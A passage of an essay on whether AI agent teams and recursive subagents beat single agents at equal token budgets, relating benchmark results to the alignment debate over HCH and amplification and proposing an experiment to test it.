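| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts across many documents | 31.8% | about 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench: common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported software problems | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench: jobs at the command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
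| PlanCraft: planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

A question about a company merger shows why a team of agents did well on finance tasks. A single agent searched the news, then the official filings, and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough. In the team, one agent researched news and regulation, a second the filings, and a third the effect on operations. These searches can proceed separately, as can searches for the boards of different companies.

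In PlanCraft, one agent could build a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks onto the grid and crafting. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs were pointless, and discussing them used up the budget.

The budgets were only roughly equal, because Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps rather than the number of tokens. They put the lead-agent design's overhead at 285%, which means it used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the losses are good evidence against delegation on those tasks, but the gain in finance may be partly due to the extra tokens. The extra tokens probably don't explain the whole gain, since the same overhead brought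 no improvement on BrowseComp-Plus.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The single agent's success rate can't be the whole explanation, because a single agent did almost equally well on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet adding subagents nearly doubled the score on one and lowered it on the other.

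### More tokens, fresh windows or a better split

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of spending in agents that answer questions about data. When GPT-5.5 worked as an orchestrated team, it made 4 to 16 times as many model calls as when it worked alone. The researchers then rejected every final answer from a single agent until it had made as many calls as the team had on the same task. This agent behaved only slightly more like the team, and it did not do clearly better than an agent that only had to look at the data once before answering. The team's gains evidently did not come from extra calls alone. But the single agent still cost well under two thirds as much as the team, and an agent forced to continue after giving its final answer may waste the extra calls.

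Fresh context windows explain more. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a task with W independent branches, each of length L. In the model, an agent makes more errors as its context fills, so the cost of a branch grows with the square of the text in the window:

- One window for everything: cost proportional to (W × L)²
- A fresh window for each branch: cost proportional to W × L²

With five branches, a single window uses five times as many tokens as separate windows, not counting the tokens needed to brief each new window. One agent that clears its window between branches also gets this saving, so the paper calls the second agent "incidental".

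Moonshot's results on BrowseComp fit this, since a single K2.5 that discarded old context came close to the swarm's score. *SearchSwarm* (2026) classifies its own subagents as context management for a single agent, because they are the same model with fresh context windows.

A subagent that runs the same model as its lead is like a copy of Hugh in HCH, who is the same person with a fresh mind. We don't object that HCH has only one worker, so sharing a model doesn't show that subagents are just tool use. In principle, Hugh could do everything the tree does by working through the pieces himself, one after another, with good notes, if he lived long enough. An agent with no time limit could do the same, so any further gain at equal tokens has to come from how well the system divides the work and how few tokens it wastes handing it over.

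A bad division can be very costly. In one task from *Singularity-Bench* (2026), an agent builds a server that runs a language model on four GPUs, and its score is the income per GPU-hour. The researchers ran the task again and required each agent to give subagents at least five jobs, with the same budget and hardware:

| Model | Alone | With required subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $7.31 | $10.32 |
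| GPT-6.1 Sol | $9.70 | $2.09 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had its subagents write small patches without access to a GPU, and it kept the reference server's design. When it worked alone, it had earned its income by rebuilding the engine, which was too large a job for a small patch. The table compares individual runs, so some of the difference may be due to luck.

### Larger teams

There is less evidence about large teams, and little of it concerns trees. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varies the number of agents that build a web application together. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Total tokens kept increasing throughout. These curves don't show whether larger teams built better applications, or what happens when layers of delegation are added.

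In coding, Cursor's planners could reportedly start other planners, which would make a real tree, but there seems to be no published comparison with a single agent at the same cost. In research, K2.5's swarm has many subagents but only one layer of them. There seem to be no comparable figures for mathematics.

### Whether HCH would fail as bureaucracies do

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people who are optimistic about HCH have ignored much of the evidence from ordinary workplaces. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and he thinks large organisations fail because people are bad at finding clean ways to divide a problem that nobody has divided before. HCH's defenders usually answer that bureaucrats play politics, whereas Hugh's copies all want to help. Wentworth replies that most bureaucrats want to help too.

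He gives the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law. Together they will usually write a worse contract than a business owner who is also an expert in law, because each lacks knowledge that would tell them what to ask the other. Software companies have the same trouble with designers who can't program and programmers who don't understand the design. A general solution would be worth a lot of money, but nobody has found one after centuries of trying.

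Wentworth also cites an experiment by Ought in which people worked in relay on a mathematical programming problem. Each person had a few minutes and left notes in a shared document for the next. A participant told him that people spent most of their turn catching up and kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. The experiment used a chain of workers, so it doesn't directly test a tree, but a parent who writes a sub-question has to explain just as much in just as little time.

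A plan to make AI safe through HCH needs nearly every problem to divide well, along with its sub-problems. Nobody in this debate denies that some do, and Wentworth mentions production lines and competitive markets. But a single problem that doesn't divide can spoil the result. Adding more copies won't help if Hugh has misstated the original question. It also won't help him tell an expert from an impressive fraud, because he'd need some expertise to know which of his copies had judged correctly.

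Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, is also sceptical of HCH, but he didn't accept the comparison with bureaucracies. He argued that economists attribute most of the waste in organisations to their members' different interests. HCH would not have that problem and would have an endless supply of free labour, so he saw no clear reason why it should fail in the same way. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups with about 20 people who mostly did share a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

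Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed to a different advantage of copies. A human organisation has to train every employee in its procedures, whereas a tree that runs on one model can develop an elaborate procedure once and use it at every node. Wentworth accepted this, but thought anyone who relies on it should test it on people first. Shah had also predicted that the relay would fail, because a few minutes is too short to explain anything difficult, and would have been more optimistic if each person had half an hour. Other defenders of HCH add that it needn't be efficient, so it could devote 99% of its effort to rival teams that check and criticise each other, which no company could afford.

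An experiment in *PACE* is relevant to the disagreement between Wentworth and Wei Dai, although it was run for a different purpose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, choose among four candidates. Every copy was given the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favoured the right one, but each copy was given only two of these. Together the copies had all the information they needed to choose correctly, and none had an incentive to withhold any.

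| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One copy that saw all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate with irrelevant messages from other problems | 24.8% |
| Debate among the five copies | 18.2% |

The debate used about 30 times as many tokens as the one copy that saw everything. In 94% of cases, at least one agent left out some of its private evidence. An agent that had named the wrong candidate almost never changed its answer once its four peers had done the same.

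So shared aims weren't enough, as Wentworth would expect. But the model is weak by current standards, and the copies talked as equals. In HCH, a parent could have asked each copy to list its criteria and then decided for herself, which would have made a hard group discussion problem simple. A lead agent can do the same if it knows that the evidence is divided.

The contract example also applies less to language models than to people, because a subagent has as much knowledge of law and business as its parent. It lacks particular facts, such as the accounts department's rule about half cents, but those are easier to put in a brief than a legal education would be.

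### What the turn to reinforcement learning shows

Wei Dai has since asked more broadly whether current models reason too poorly for amplification to take them very far, given that AI companies now improve them mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If so, the fault might lie in the models, in human reasoning (in which case HCH was never going to work), or in reasoning itself.

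According to one answer, the models were partly at fault, which could be fixed, but HCH also has a deeper limit because thinking can't replace missing evidence. Measuring something often takes far less work than deducing it. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until no amount of thought can correct them. This limit applies less to subagents that can search the web and run tests than to a tree that only thinks.

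According to the same answer, companies may not have abandoned amplification. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from a model solving a problem slowly and then learning to solve it faster. That is close to amplification followed by distillation, except that the model thinks for longer instead of consulting copies of itself. According to a further reply, this works only if the model already has some sense of which approaches are promising. It can get that sense from the many checkable examples in mathematics and programming, up to roughly human ability but perhaps not far beyond it.

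*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a fixable fault. Models have only a weak tendency to divide up a long text, it argues, because neither predicting text nor the usual training of agents teaches them to do it. At modest budgets, reinforcement learning didn't explore enough to discover good strategies. The researchers had to show the model examples first. In one strategy, each agent reads the next slice of a document, updates a running result and delegates the rest to another agent. (This is delegation in form, but it works like Ought's chain.)

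The preference for reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence against amplification. Companies have an obvious reason to use reinforcement learning, since it produces results quickly wherever a program can check the answer. Moonshot also used it to teach K2.5 to delegate, and *Recursive Agent Optimization* uses it to teach delegation too. But neither project shows that a tree can keep improving over many rounds, as amplification would require.

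### An experiment that would separate the two readings

*When to Use Subagents* (2026) comes close to the right test. It runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro on two sets of tasks, one of them for deep research, with one, two or three levels of recursion. Deeper nesting tended to lower the scores and use more tokens, which counts against nesting on those tasks. But, as in the small test of Recursive Language Models, many parts of the tasks were probably too small to need a second layer.

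Claude Code's depth setting makes it easy to compare one layer with three, but a better experiment would also include a single agent that manages its own context:

| Version | How it copes with a full context window |
|---|---|
| One agent | Clears the window and continues from its notes |
| One layer | Starts subagents that can't delegate |
| Three layers | Starts subagents that can start their own |

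Every node would use the same model and tools. All three versions would have the same total token budget, which would cover briefs, reports and anything an agent has to reread. Running each version at several budgets would show whether an advantage persists or appears only when tokens are scarce.

The choice of task is harder, because size alone doesn't make nesting useful. Suppose a fault lies somewhere in ten services, each with three million tokens of logs, and the model has a window of one million. No agent can read even one service's logs at once, but a lead agent could start 40 subagents, give each a slice and read 40 short reports. The task should also require an agent to start reading the logs before it can tell how to divide them. One service's logs might need dividing by customer and another's by hour. With one layer, a subagent that discovers this has to report back to the lead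 agent, as with the merger in the board-members query, while with three layers it can act on the discovery itself.

If subagents are just parallel tool use with a manager, the single agent should do about as well as both teams with the same number of tokens, though it would take longer. If the system gains ability in the way HCH is meant to, the version with three layers should do best, and its lead should grow as the tasks get larger. It may also turn out that one layer of subagents beats a single agent but further layers add nothing. In that case, delegation would be useful without the recursion that makes HCH more than a team.

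A further comparison would test Wentworth's argument. In some runs, an expert who knows the logs would decide in advance how to divide the problem, and in others the agents would decide for themselves. If nesting helped only when the expert divided the problem, that would mean the tree structure works but the agents lack good ways to split problems.

The researchers would also need to test a model trained to delegate, and give the single agent as much training in keeping notes as that model had in delegating. Otherwise the deeper tree might fail only because nobody had taught the model to use it.
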